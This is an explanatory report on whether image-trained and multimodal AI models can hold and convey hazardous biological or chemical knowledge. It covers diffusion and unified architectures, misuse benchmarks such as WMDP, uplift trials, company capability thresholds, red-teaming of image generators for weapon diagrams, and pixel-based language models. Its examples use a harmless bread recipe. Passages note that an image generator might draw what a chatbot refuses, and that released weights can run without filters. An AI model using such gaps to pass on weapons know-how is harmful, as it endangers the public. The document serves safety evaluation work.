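# Can image-trained AI models acquire dangerous biological and chemical knowledge?

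## What image models learn from, and what a biological or chemical misuse test measures

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces a picture from a written prompt. Early ones made illustrations and photographic scenes, and recent ones also make posters, slides and infographics with paragraphs of legible text. Companies that build large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test them for their potential to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. This report examines whether a model that learned from pictures can also hold and pass on hazardous knowledge, meaning technical information that would materially help someone make or use such a weapon.

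A recipe for white bread can serve as a harmless example to illustrate the terms. It calls for 500 grams of flour, 350 of water, 7 of dried yeast and 10 of salt, an hour's rise, and 35 minutes in the oven at 220 °C. Somebody can write the recipe down, draw it as an infographic with numbered bowls and an oven dial, or film a baker making it. The text and the infographic both give the oven temperature, but only the film shows how dough moves once it has been kneaded enough.

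### Three meanings of "image model"

The phrase "image model" can refer to what a model learned from, what it takes in, or what it puts out, which often differ. A model's training modality is the kind of data it learns from, such as text, images, video or biological sequences. A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text, so a user can upload a photo of the bread infographic and get the oven temperature in a sentence. In the usual design, described in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an encoder turns the picture into numbers, a connector converts those numbers into a form a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. Such a system learned most of what it can say about bread from text.

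| | Learns from | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | text | text | text |
| Vision-language model | text, images with captions | images and text | text |
| Text-to-image model | images with captions, plus whatever its language component learned from | text, sometimes images | pictures |
| Unified multimodal model | text, images with captions | text and images | text and pictures |

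The first column matters most for hazardous knowledge, and it is the one that a user can't observe.

### From a prompt to a picture

Most text-to-image models work by diffusion, which means that they learn to remove noise from pictures. Training starts with a picture and its caption, say the bread infographic and the words "how to bake a white loaf, step by step". A compression component (a variational autoencoder, or VAE) shrinks the picture to a small grid of numbers. The training program then adds random noise to the grid over many small steps. At step t the grid becomes

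xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

where ε is fresh noise and βₜ sets how much of it the step adds. After enough steps only noise remains. A neural network, the denoiser, receives the noisy grid, the step number and a numerical version of the caption, and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, lets the denoiser subtract its predictions a little at a time under the guidance of the user's prompt, and has the VAE expand the result into pixels.

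The text encoder, the language component that steers the generator, converts the caption or prompt into numbers and brings what it learned in text training into the image model. Zhao and colleagues recount that Stable Diffusion used a frozen encoder from CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with captions, while Google's Imagen used T5, a language model trained on text. (Developers keep a frozen encoder's weights fixed while they train the rest of the model.) Encoders have since grown into full language models. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a 20-billion-parameter denoiser steered by a frozen 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. *Lens* (2026) presents a generator that takes its text features from GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter language model.

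*A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) tests how much the encoder contributes by changing it while keeping the denoiser design, the training recipe and the 46 million text-image pairs the same. *Lens* reports that a generator trained only on English captions also followed prompts in other languages. This is hard to explain except through the encoder, which had learned those languages from its own training on text. The result doesn't show that the generator gains procedural knowledge in the same way, since it could follow a French prompt for bread without having learned the right oven temperature.

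Suppose a user asks for "a poster explaining how to bake white bread, with the oven temperature", and the poster comes back with 220 °C on it. The prompt didn't contain the number. It could have come from the denoiser, which processed many captioned baking posters in training. It could have come through the text encoder, if text training left a trace of the temperature in the numbers that steer the denoiser. Or a language model could have added it to the prompt before the image generator ran. *Lens* has a "Reasoner" that rewrites vague requests as detailed prompts, and the thinking mode described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) also uses live web search. If a language model supplies the temperature, the image generator needs no baking knowledge and only has to render the text correctly.

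Text also enters training through captions. The Qwen team collected billions of image-text pairs, about 27% of them in a "design" category that includes posters, user interfaces and presentation slides. It kept many of the noisy captions that websites had originally attached to pictures because they carry real-world knowledge, such as plant names, that machine-written captions often lack. Tencent's team started from more than 10 billion images, kept nearly 5 billion, and trained on captions of roughly 30 to 1,000 words, according to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). Its captioning pipeline includes a tool that extracts any writing inside an image and passes it to the model that writes the caption. A bread infographic can therefore enter training twice, once as pixels and once as a caption that may spell out "35 minutes at 220 °C". However, the same team filtered out pictures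 with extensive text, then added back specialised collections, some of them text-related and some "knowledge-augmented". The number of recipe-like images that remain is unknown.

Some models learn from pixels alone. PixelRNN, an early example that Zhao and colleagues describe, generates a picture one pixel at a time, basing each on the pixels before it, and needs no captions. Such a model has no way to take a request for, say, a bread poster. Developers must train a generator on words before it can respond to them, and for practically every generator now in use, "image-trained" means "trained on images together with a good deal of language".

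### One model for words and pictures

A unified multimodal model both answers in text and generates images. The simplest design is autoregressive, like a language model. It produces a sequence one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. Developers can extend this to pictures by building a codebook of visual tokens, so that a picture also becomes a sequence of tokens. One network can then continue "The oven temperature is" with a number, and "Draw the recipe:" with several thousand image tokens.

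Developers have since combined this approach with diffusion. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts unified models into three types: purely autoregressive models, such as Chameleon; models such as BAGEL, in which one transformer (the standard network design for language) processes text and images together but predicts the images by diffusion; and looser combinations, in which a vision-language model passes its embeddings (internal numerical representations) to a separate diffusion model. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) falls between these types. Its autoregressive model predicts discrete image tokens, and its diffusion model turns their internal representations into a finished picture.

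HunyuanImage 3.0 is a clear example of how much an image model can inherit from text training. Tencent started with a finished language model of over 80 billion parameters rather than an image generator, added components for encoding pictures, and trained it to produce text by next-token prediction and images by diffusion. Whatever the language model had learned about bread was in the network before it generated any images, though the later training on pictures may have erased some of it.

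OpenAI (2025) described DALL·E as a diffusion model and GPT-4o's image generator as an autoregressive model inside the chat model. In its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the company claimed that the new generator "can use everything it knows". It gave no measurement with this description of the design, so experiments are needed to establish whether facts pass from the text side to the picture.

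The border between the families is blurry. The three-way sorting above counts Qwen-Image as a loosely assembled unified model, whereas the Qwen team describes it as a diffusion model with a vision-language model as its encoder. Both descriptions fit. For misuse, the label matters less than how much of the system was trained on language and how knowledge from that part can reach the image.

### Knowledge, capability and uplift

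Tests for biological and chemical misuse measure at least three different quantities: knowledge, capability and uplift. People often quote a result for one as if it were a result for another. In bread baking, knowledge is stating that the oven should be at 220 °C. Capability is using such facts, for example to diagnose what went wrong with a loaf described as dense and sour. Uplift is how much better a person bakes with the model than with other available means, such as a cookbook and a search engine. A model can state many baking facts and still provide no uplift to someone who owns a decent cookbook.

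Knowledge is the easiest of these to test. The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its questions are multiple choice with four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The conference version has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and the rest on cybersecurity. WMDP is a proxy because it tests knowledge adjacent to weapons work, since nobody can responsibly publish the dangerous questions themselves. Li and colleagues looked for facts that are precursors, neighbours or components of hazardous ones. If a bread recipe were the secret, the questions would cover how yeast produces gas or how a baker makes brioche, but not the recipe itself. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, and two more experts cross-checked each biology and chemistry question.

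Li and colleagues set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release. They tested two open models on these questions before and after a procedure meant to erase hazardous knowledge, and each time accuracy was similar on the withheld and public questions. This is decent evidence that WMDP tracks more sensitive quiz knowledge, but it isn't evidence about anything beyond quizzes, since both sets are multiple choice. Li and colleagues conclude that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the knowledge it has into a sequence of working steps.

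High scores have also become common. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which compares four openly available models, Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% on the biology questions and 76.5% on the chemistry questions, and the lowest-scoring model reached 78.1% and 64.6%. Some of this reflects test-taking strategy rather than knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous text out of training data, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. The study therefore discarded every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, compare the WMDP questions to a science quiz and consider the benchmark largely saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between strong models.

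A more basic difficulty is that WMDP's scoring method doesn't work on image generators. Li and colleagues check which of the letters A, B, C and D a model rates most probable, and a diffusion model has no probabilities for letters. A tester could put the questions to the language model that serves as the text encoder, but even an alarming score wouldn't show that the knowledge reaches the picture. Such a score is quite possible, since gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the encoder in *Lens*, scored 86.3% on the biology questions. Inside an image generator, however, the encoder never composes an answer. Qwen-Image, for instance, passes the numbers from the encoder's last layer to the denoiser. To learn what reaches the picture, a tester needs an image-mode test, in which the model must answer in a generated picture that somebody then grades.

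Capability tests are closer to laboratory work. In the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, models troubleshoot laboratory protocols, often from a photograph or figure together with text. Ho and Berg find it much more informative than WMDP because it tests practical know-how that is hard to look up; expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields. Knowledge and capability can also differ. Shanghai AI Lab tested them separately in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and rated biological protocol troubleshooting as lower risk than hazardous biological knowledge.

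Expert red-teaming comes closer to measuring uplift and doesn't require recruiting novices. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an exercise in which specialists broke weapons scenarios into stages, wrote down what the internet alone would provide for each stage, and then tried to get something better from the model. The model mostly saved them time. The method depends heavily on the experts' judgement of what a less skilled person could do with an answer, which they may overestimate or underestimate.

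A controlled trial measures uplift directly. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the groups with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. The trials did not test whether participants could carry out their plans. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot with eight people and basic protocols. It saw no sign of uplift, but the internet-only participants did so well that there was little room for any. The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence about the model's effect, though it is slight evidence that untrained people can do some lab work.

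Even a well-run trial is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring scale. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic's published criteria for Claude Opus 4 set the threshold for significant added risk at five times the internet-only baseline of 25%. That would be 125%, which is impossible unless scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not give the range.

Developers make decisions using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a company's own framework requires stronger safeguards. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's "High" level concerns meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which Google defines as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Its first such level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks concerns uplift to actors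 with low to medium resources that is large enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. That wording isn't limited to text, so a picture that gave the same help would also count.

In practice, the decision often depends on what a company can rule out. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a language model, reached the alert threshold for these weapons, and Google at first could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Further analysis convinced the company that the model had not. Similarly, Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it was no longer confident that it could rule out uplift to people with a basic scientific background.

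## Three views on whether image generators carry technical misuse risk

The tests a company needs to rule out that its image generator would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon depend on where it expects such help to come from. On the different-risk view, image generators do harm through deception and abusive pictures, and technical knowledge is a problem for text models. On the no-barrier view, a procedure is as dangerous in an image as in text, so the risk depends on what information is in the training data and how well someone can extract it. On the inheritance view, any knowledge of chemistry in an image generator comes from the language model inside it, so testing that language model is enough.

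Few people have defended any of these views at length. Most of the evidence about who holds them comes from what companies chose to test and from system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models.

### OpenAI's addendum of March 2025

OpenAI drew on all three views in its addendum on GPT-4o's image generator. It named three abilities that set the generator apart from DALL·E and created new risks: transforming uploaded pictures, photorealism, and following detailed instructions, including requests for rendered text and instructional diagrams. In line with the no-barrier view, it warned that without safety controls the generator could provide "schematics and instructions for making weapons".

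The published tests fit the different-risk view better. OpenAI measured how often the whole system, including its filters, produced an image that broke its content policies. The policy on illicit activities covers advice on weapons, violent wrongdoing and theft. OpenAI tested this policy with 25 examples from human testers and 309 machine-written ones, compared with a total of 1,291 for erotic content and 2,893 for violent, abusive or hateful images. With every safeguard on, the system avoided unsafe output on 97.7% of the 309 machine-written examples, so it produced about seven unsafe images. It scored 99.9% on the 25 human examples. Single pass-or-fail grades on 25 examples can't produce that score, so OpenAI presumably graded them repeatedly or gave partial credit.

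These scores are nearly useless as evidence about hazardous knowledge, because OpenAI recorded whether a picture violated the policy but not whether its instructions would have worked. With good filters, even a generator that had plenty of hazardous knowledge would score well. A generator could also score badly without any such knowledge, by drawing plausible-looking but wrong instructions that violate the policy.

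For the most severe risks, OpenAI relied on its earlier evaluations of the language model, GPT-4o. A footnote explains that the company's Preparedness Framework, which contains its capability thresholds, required no further evaluations for the launch. The *GPT-4o System Card* rates that model borderline medium for persuasion and low in the framework's other three categories, including chemical and biological risk. So OpenAI treated the new ability to draw weapon schematics as a reason to add filters but not to run a new capability test. This makes sense only if a model that offers little dangerous help in text can't offer much more in a picture, which is the inheritance view.

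### Image generators pose a different kind of risk

The case for the different-risk view has five premises.

1. The serious harms of generated pictures come from what they appear to show. People use them for deepfakes, sexual imagery and deception.
2. Help with a biological or chemical weapon depends on scientific knowledge, which is outside the scope of a tool for making pictures or video. This is the position in OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), written for a video generator.
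3. A picture can't run code or answer a follow-up question. OpenAI used the point about code in its 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0. The point about follow-up questions is a reconstruction.
4. Captions describe what is visible, so a generator learns little procedure from them. This is also a reconstruction.
5. When a generator does attempt technical content, it gets the content wrong. Testers reported this in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

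If all five hold, a developer can limit its testing to content-policy checks, meaning tests of whether forbidden kinds of picture reach the user.

The premise about deception has good support. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), writing for NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro with 30 false claims about politicians, public health and major brands, and it produced images to support all 30. However, a generator that readily produces misleading images may or may not draw accurate protocols, so the audit is not evidence for or against the other four premises.

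The claim about scope is easier to challenge. OpenAI reported no evidence that Sora posed a significant chemical or biological risk, but it based its argument on the kind of tool Sora is, not on a test result. That was reasonable for a product that made clips of up to 20 seconds. But in the same document OpenAI called Sora a foundation for models that can "understand and simulate the real world". A model that simulates kneading well enough to show when dough is ready has learned something about baking, whatever its makers intended it for. The argument therefore has to be checked again each time the tool improves, and OpenAI's published results give no sign that it did so for Sora's successor. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) advertises more accurate physics and reports safety scores in six categories, none of which concerns biology or chemistry: sexual content with a real person's likeness,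 sexual content without one, self-harm, violence and gore, political persuasion, and extremism or hate.

OpenAI had red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it) ask DALL·E 3 for diagrams and visual instructions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI wrote that the risks here differ from those of text-only models and that the testers found them minimal because the pictures were inaccurate, the system refused some requests, and a weapon also requires materials and equipment that are hard to get. The need for materials applies just as much to a chatbot's answer. The refusals came from safeguards, so they don't show what the model could have drawn. Inaccuracy is the only reason specific to image generators, and it was a finding about one model in 2023. The testers found errors in every science they tried. If a later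 generator makes fewer errors, this reason for considering the risk minimal becomes weaker.

An image generator's inability to run code matters for cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, which need working software. It hardly matters for biology and chemistry, where a person carries out the steps and can follow a printed recipe. OpenAI has narrowed its use of this argument: for Images 2.0 it cited the lack of code to set aside both cybersecurity and self-improvement, but its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* applies the argument only to self-improvement.

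A person whose loaf comes out dense can't ask a finished poster what went wrong. But image generators are now often built into chatbots, and OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) presents refinement through conversation as a feature. A user could therefore describe the dense loaf and ask for a corrected poster. A supporter of the different-risk view can fairly reply that the diagnosis then comes from the chat model, which the company tests anyway, but in doing so they concede a good deal to the inheritance view.

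The premise about captions is probably true of most photographs. A typical caption for a film of a baker would mention a woman kneading dough in a sunlit kitchen, but not that she kneads for ten minutes. Longer captions don't necessarily include the timing. OpenAI trained Sora on highly descriptive captions, but such a caption can describe the kitchen thoroughly and still omit how long she kneads. The premise fails for pictures that show a procedure, such as the bread infographic. No developer has reported how many such pictures on hazardous subjects remain in its training data.

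### Modality is no barrier

Nobody seems to have published a complete argument for the no-barrier view. The version here is reconstructed from how OpenAI describes and tests its products.

1. A page of text is also a picture. Anyone can photograph a written procedure, and at a decent resolution the pixels preserve every word and number.
2. A large model can learn from visual data in much the same way as from text.
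3. A generator that renders legible text and coherent diagrams can put what it has learned into a picture.
4. A reader can follow instructions equally well from a picture and from a text file.

Developers therefore have to test what a model can put into an image, because nobody can judge the risk from the kind of data the model handles.

The first and last premises are hard to dispute. A photograph of a recipe card contains the recipe, and a cook can work from the photograph. Someone who prefers plain text can transcribe it or have a vision-language model do it.

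The best support in developers' own words for the premise about learning is OpenAI's comparison of Sora's visual patches to the tokens used by language models. Language models gained broad abilities by training on tokens, which put code, mathematics and many human languages into one format. Sora trains on patches, which are blocks of compressed video that each cover a small area for a short time. This similarity doesn't establish that patches teach a model facts as efficiently as words do, but researchers have trained language models on pictures of text, so the possibility isn't purely hypothetical.

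OpenAI said it designed its 2025 image generator, GPT-4o, to produce the "workhorse imagery" that people use to share information, such as diagrams and logos. It also claimed that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 objects in one picture, while other systems struggled with about five to eight. This matters more for a diagram of a procedure than for art, because it could determine whether all the steps and their labels fit.

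The weak point in this argument is that a model may not learn, or be able to reproduce, everything in its training data. It may never learn to read a photographed page, for example, because a handful of such pages among billions of landscapes and product photos have little influence on its weights. Image output also has less room for information than text output. The generator described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) can produce up to 64,000 tokens of text but only 4,000 tokens of image. The two kinds of token aren't equivalent, since image tokens also have to encode colour and shape, but a long protocol would need several pictures. Google DeepMind lists small text, long paragraphs and full pages among the things this model renders poorly.

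A supporter can accept all of this and still hold a more modest version of the view, which is that we can't assume a model lacks the knowledge just because it was trained on images. That is enough to justify an image-mode test. The stronger version, that a model has whatever information its training pixels contained, is almost certainly false. OpenAI's later practice commits it only to the modest version. For Images 2.5, OpenAI took biology and cybersecurity questions written for language models and required the image generator to answer them inside a picture, which a company can do even if it expects the model to fail.

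### The risk comes from the language model

The inheritance view has the clearest corporate holder, Google DeepMind, and the argument can be put in four steps.

1. A modern image generator gets its technical knowledge from the language model it contains or grew out of.
2. Training on pictures adds no significant hazardous knowledge of its own. This is a reconstruction.
3. A picture conveys technical detail no better than a text answer does. This too is a reconstruction.
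4. The developer has tested the language model, or a more capable relative, and found it below the capability threshold.

Therefore the image generator is also below the threshold. Let T be the threshold and c the level of dangerous capability in an output. Premises 1 to 3 amount to c(picture) ≤ c(text), and the test result is c(text) < T, so c(picture) < T.

Developers assert the first premise freely when they advertise. OpenAI wrote that native image generation lets GPT-4o "link its knowledge between text and images", and Google DeepMind credits its generator with using Gemini's real-world knowledge for complex infographics. A sample picture in OpenAI's *Esittelyssä 4o-kuvan luonti*, the Finnish edition of the launch post, shows a whiteboard with the idea as a formula. The text on it proposes to model p(text, pixels, sound) directly with one large transformer, and lists "vast world knowledge"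 as a benefit for image generation. The formula stands for a joint probability distribution, meaning the probability of text, pixels and sound occurring together. For text and pixels alone it splits into

p(text, pixels) = p(text) · p(pixels | text)

where the second factor is the probability of a picture given the words. In an ideal model of this kind, the temperature on a bread poster and the temperature in a written answer would draw on the same learned relationships, and testing one would reveal a lot about the other. Real training only approximates the distribution, and a whiteboard in a promotional picture is no guide to how good the approximation is.

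In February 2026, Google DeepMind applied the inheritance view to Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Gemini 3.1 Pro, then its most generally capable model, had reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels in testing. Google DeepMind's assessments indicated that the image model was likely to perform similarly, so the company was confident that the image model was also unlikely to reach any level. The model card gives no figures from those assessments. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists newer image models, including Nano Banana 2.1 from October 2026, so the February card shows the company's reasoning at that date and may not reflect its current practice.

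Google built Gemini 3.1 Flash Image on Gemini 3 Flash, not on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on tests of another model, Gemini 3 Pro, because Flash is the less capable of the two. Using a stronger model's tests is a sensible way to save effort when capability runs along a single scale. But an image model can be less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro in general and still be better at the relevant task, producing an accurate labelled diagram.

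GPT-4o's speech output provides a precedent for the inheritance view, since OpenAI found that it did not meaningfully increase the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework. The precedent is only partly relevant, however, because speech delivers the same words as text, while a diagram can show where a part goes or what a result should look like. If pictures add anything to text, it is likely to be this kind of visual information.

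The inequality could fail in other ways. If a generator has a separate denoiser, the denoiser may have learned facts that the text encoder lacks. Even a unified model can have knowledge that appears in its images but not in its text. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found in *Modal Aphasia* that ChatGPT-5 made over seven times as many errors when describing famous film posters as when drawing them. If the same were true of hazardous diagrams, a text test would understate what the generator can draw.

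Tools can also make an image generator more accurate. Google DeepMind's generator scored 1,114 for factual accuracy in infographics with thinking and web search turned on, and 1,074 without them. On the usual Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, the version with tools would win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons against the version without them. This modest gain comes from outside the model's weights, so a test of the language model would account for it only if the testers had given that model similar tools.

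Even if every premise is true, the argument settles the question only when the language model is below the threshold, because the image generator must then be below it as well. When the language model is above the threshold, the image generator could be on either side, and testing the language model again won't show which. Anthropic's stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 suggest that this case is no longer remote. A developer who builds an image generator on such a model can assume that the generator is also above the threshold and apply the same protections, or it can measure what the pictures contain.

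### What each view would have a developer test

Suppose the white bread recipe were the hazardous knowledge. A developer with the different-risk view would send adversarial prompts to the finished product and count how many posters of the recipe reach the user. A developer with the no-barrier view would switch the filters off, ask for the poster, and check whether it shows 220 °C. A developer with the inheritance view would question the language model in text, without generating a poster.

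| View | Test | What a reassuring result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Different risk | Content-policy checks on the finished product | Whether the model could give accurate instructions without its filters |
| No barrier | Image-mode tests | Whether the model lacked the knowledge or only failed to render it |
| Inheritance | Biology and chemistry tests of the language model | Whether pictures reveal anything that text answers don't |

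The tests can produce different results for the same generator. If the language model writes 220 °C but the poster has a smudge where the number should be, a text test flags a risk and an image-mode test doesn't. The image-mode result is correct for the current product, while the text result is a useful warning about the next version, which may render numbers better. If the language model writes 180 °C and the poster shows 220 °C, the text test misses the risk. In both cases a good filter could keep the poster from the user, and the generator would then pass the content-policy check. That result is valid for a service that the company runs itself, but much less informative for a model whose weights the company releases, since users can then run it without the filters.

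### The four questions that divide the views

Most of the disagreement comes down to four factual questions.

1. Entry: can a model learn technical procedures from images? The no-barrier view depends on a yes, at least for pictures that contain text or diagrams. The different-risk view depends on the amount being small. The inheritance view can survive either answer, provided that pictures teach the model nothing hazardous that it hadn't already learned from text.

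2. Transfer: does knowledge cross between images and words inside a model? There are two directions here, and they matter for different reasons. If facts from text reach the picture, an image generator can be dangerous even if its training pictures were harmless. If facts from pictures reach text, a written test can find them. The inheritance view needs the second direction to work reliably whenever pictures have taught the model something hazardous, and advertisements about world knowledge mostly concern the first.

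3. Accuracy: does the knowledge come out correctly in the picture? A bread poster with nine correct steps and an oven at 22 °C is a failed recipe. The different-risk view relied heavily on such errors in 2023. Google DeepMind still listed factual accuracy as a limitation of its generator in 2026, so the answer depends on how often errors occur, how serious they are, and whether a novice would notice them.

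4. Added value: does the picture help anyone more than the text models and websites they could use instead? DALL·E 3's testers asked this about forged documents. OpenAI reported that the model had a limited ability to make convincing ones and that other applications were still more effective. A critic could concede entry, transfer and accuracy and still see no uplift, on the grounds that a chatbot would give the same person the same facts with less trouble. But that reply assumes that the chatbot would answer. If it refuses and the image generator on the same website doesn't, the picture adds something even though it contains no fact that the chatbot lacks.

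## Whether technical knowledge can be learned from images

The most direct test of whether a model can learn knowledge from pixels has been to train language models on images of text. These models are very different from image generators, but because they never receive the text itself, anything they learn from training must come from pixels. If a model can learn English this way, then saving a bread recipe as an image doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning the recipe.

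### PIXEL, a language model trained on pictures of text

In *Language Modelling with Pixels*, Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022) trained a model called PIXEL on about 3.1 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. For a sentence such as "Preheat the oven to 220 °C", training works as follows.

1. A renderer draws the text as one long line on a strip 16 pixels high and 8,464 pixels wide. The strip has as many pixels as a square picture of 368 × 368, and holds about 185 words on average.
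2. The program cuts the strip into 529 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, roughly three to a word. The cuts often go through the middle of a letter.
3. It masks (hides) a quarter of the patches, in runs of one to six, so that a typical run covers about a word, such as "oven".
4. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a decoder predicts the pixels of the masked ones.
5. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average squared error

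L = (1/|M|) · Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

where M is the set of masked patches that contain text, xᵢ is the true (normalised) pixel values of patch i, and x̂ᵢ is the prediction.

The model gets no dictionary, captions or labels, but training still rewards learning language, because the best way to predict the missing pixels is to work out the missing word. If 210 and 220 seem equally likely, the formula gives the lowest expected error to a pixel-by-pixel average of the two, which looks like a smudge.

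Rust and colleagues compared PIXEL with BERT, a text-trained model of similar size that had learned from nearly the same data. Both models received further training on labelled examples of each task.

| Task | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax: naming parts of speech in English | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| Syntax: parsing English sentences | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Meaning: average over nine English tasks (GLUE) | 80.0 | 74.1 |
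| Meaning: finding answers in an English passage | 88.2 | 81.4 |
| Unfamiliar script: naming parts of speech in Coptic | 26.5 | 96.0 |
| Unfamiliar script: finding answers in a Korean passage | 14.9 | 78.0 |

PIXEL nearly matched BERT on English syntax but fell further behind on tasks that test meaning. It beat BERT in Coptic and Korean mostly because BERT's fixed vocabulary handled those languages poorly, turning about 94% of the Coptic words into a single "unknown" symbol. PIXEL has no vocabulary, so it could process any script that the renderer could draw.

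None of these tasks requires a model to recall a fact from training. In the passage tasks, the answer is in the passage. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn grammar and a good deal of meaning from pixels, but not how many facts it learns. It probably learns some, since some masked words in Wikipedia are names and dates that a model can predict only by remembering them, but Rust and colleagues didn't measure this.

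### Later pixel language models

Part of PIXEL's deficit came from how it cut text into patches. The same word could produce different patches depending on where the cuts fell. Lotz, Salesky and colleagues (2023), in *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models*, instead drew exactly two characters per patch. With this change, a 22-million-parameter model slightly outperformed the original 86-million-parameter PIXEL on the GLUE tasks, and a full-sized model scored 78.0, two points below BERT.

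Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Pre-Training on Pixels and Texts*, changed the training task so that their model, PixelGPT, predicts each patch from the patches before it. PixelGPT has almost four times as many parameters as PIXEL and averaged 74.2 on GLUE, 0.1 points higher. Learning language from pixels seems to be slow. After 10 billion patches, PixelGPT scored below 55, while text-trained versions were already near 70. It overtook PIXEL at around 200 billion patches and was still improving.

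Chai and colleagues also trained models on text and pictures of text together. When tested on pictures, a model trained on some passages in both forms scored 69.4, against 64.8 for one trained on text and pictures only separately. The first model also trained on 20% more image patches, which may explain part of the difference, and they call their work preliminary. PixelGPT outputs pictures of words, which then have to be converted into text with optical character recognition (OCR) software. The model in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) avoids that step by taking in words as small images and generating text directly.

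In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) went further, training models of up to 307 million parameters on 38 billion words in 16 languages. Their larger model averaged 76.1 over five groups of tasks, compared with 78.2 for XLM-R, a text-trained model. On the English tasks it came within 1.2 points of XLM-R, although it was trained on about 2.5 billion English words and XLM-R on about 55 billion English tokens. That is impressive for a model trained on images, but both models are tiny compared with current chatbots.

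A quick test of an image-trained model could also underestimate what it would do after modest further training, which matters if a developer releases the weights, because others could then train it further. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze PIXEL and BERT and trained only a simple classifier on top of each to separate positive from negative film reviews. PIXEL reached 66.7% and BERT 86.1%. When they trained the whole of each model, PIXEL rose to 85.9% and BERT to 92.3%.

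### Documents stored as images

A separate line of work uses images to reduce the computation needed to process long documents. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) shrank pages to small pictures, turned each picture into 64 or 100 visual tokens, and had a language model write out the text. At 640 × 640 pixels, accuracy was 98.5% on pages of 600 to 700 text tokens and 87.1% on pages of 1,200 to 1,300. At 512 × 512, it was 96.5% on the shorter pages and 59.1% on the longer ones. The longest group had only four pages, so the 87.1% and 59.1% figures are rough.

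Wei and colleagues trained DeepSeek-OCR on 30 million PDF pages paired with their text, and on 5 million drawings of chemical structures paired with a standard written notation, so their results don't show that a model can learn from images alone. The results do show that a small picture of a page can keep most of the words, and that a company can recover them with little computing per page. Wei and colleagues report that 160 graphics processors can convert 33 million pages a day into training data for other models.

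Researchers disagree about how much of that accuracy comes from reading the image. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) found that DeepSeek-OCR relies heavily on guessing likely words from context, and that its accuracy under compression fell to about 20% when the context gave no clues. This is a serious problem for technical material. A language model can guess "oven" after "preheat the", but the context may not show whether a blurred temperature is 200 or 220.

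*RAGOCR* (2026) describes a system called Glyph that renders very long texts as images and automatically searches for the font size, layout and resolution that save the most tokens without losing accuracy. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) treats several-fold compression as established, but cites a practitioner's test in which commercial models produced more reasoning tokens when they received text as images. These extra output tokens may offset part of the saving on input.

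### Text in real image collections

Image generators learn from web pictures, about half of which contain some writing, whereas PIXEL learned from neatly typeset lines. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-detection software over LAION-2B, a public collection of nearly 2 billion captioned web images, and found text in 54.6% of them. The text-heavy groups included posters, book covers, advertisements, television screenshots and presentation slides. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, used a vision-language model to sort MetaCLIP, another collection of 2 billion images, and found text in 50.3%.

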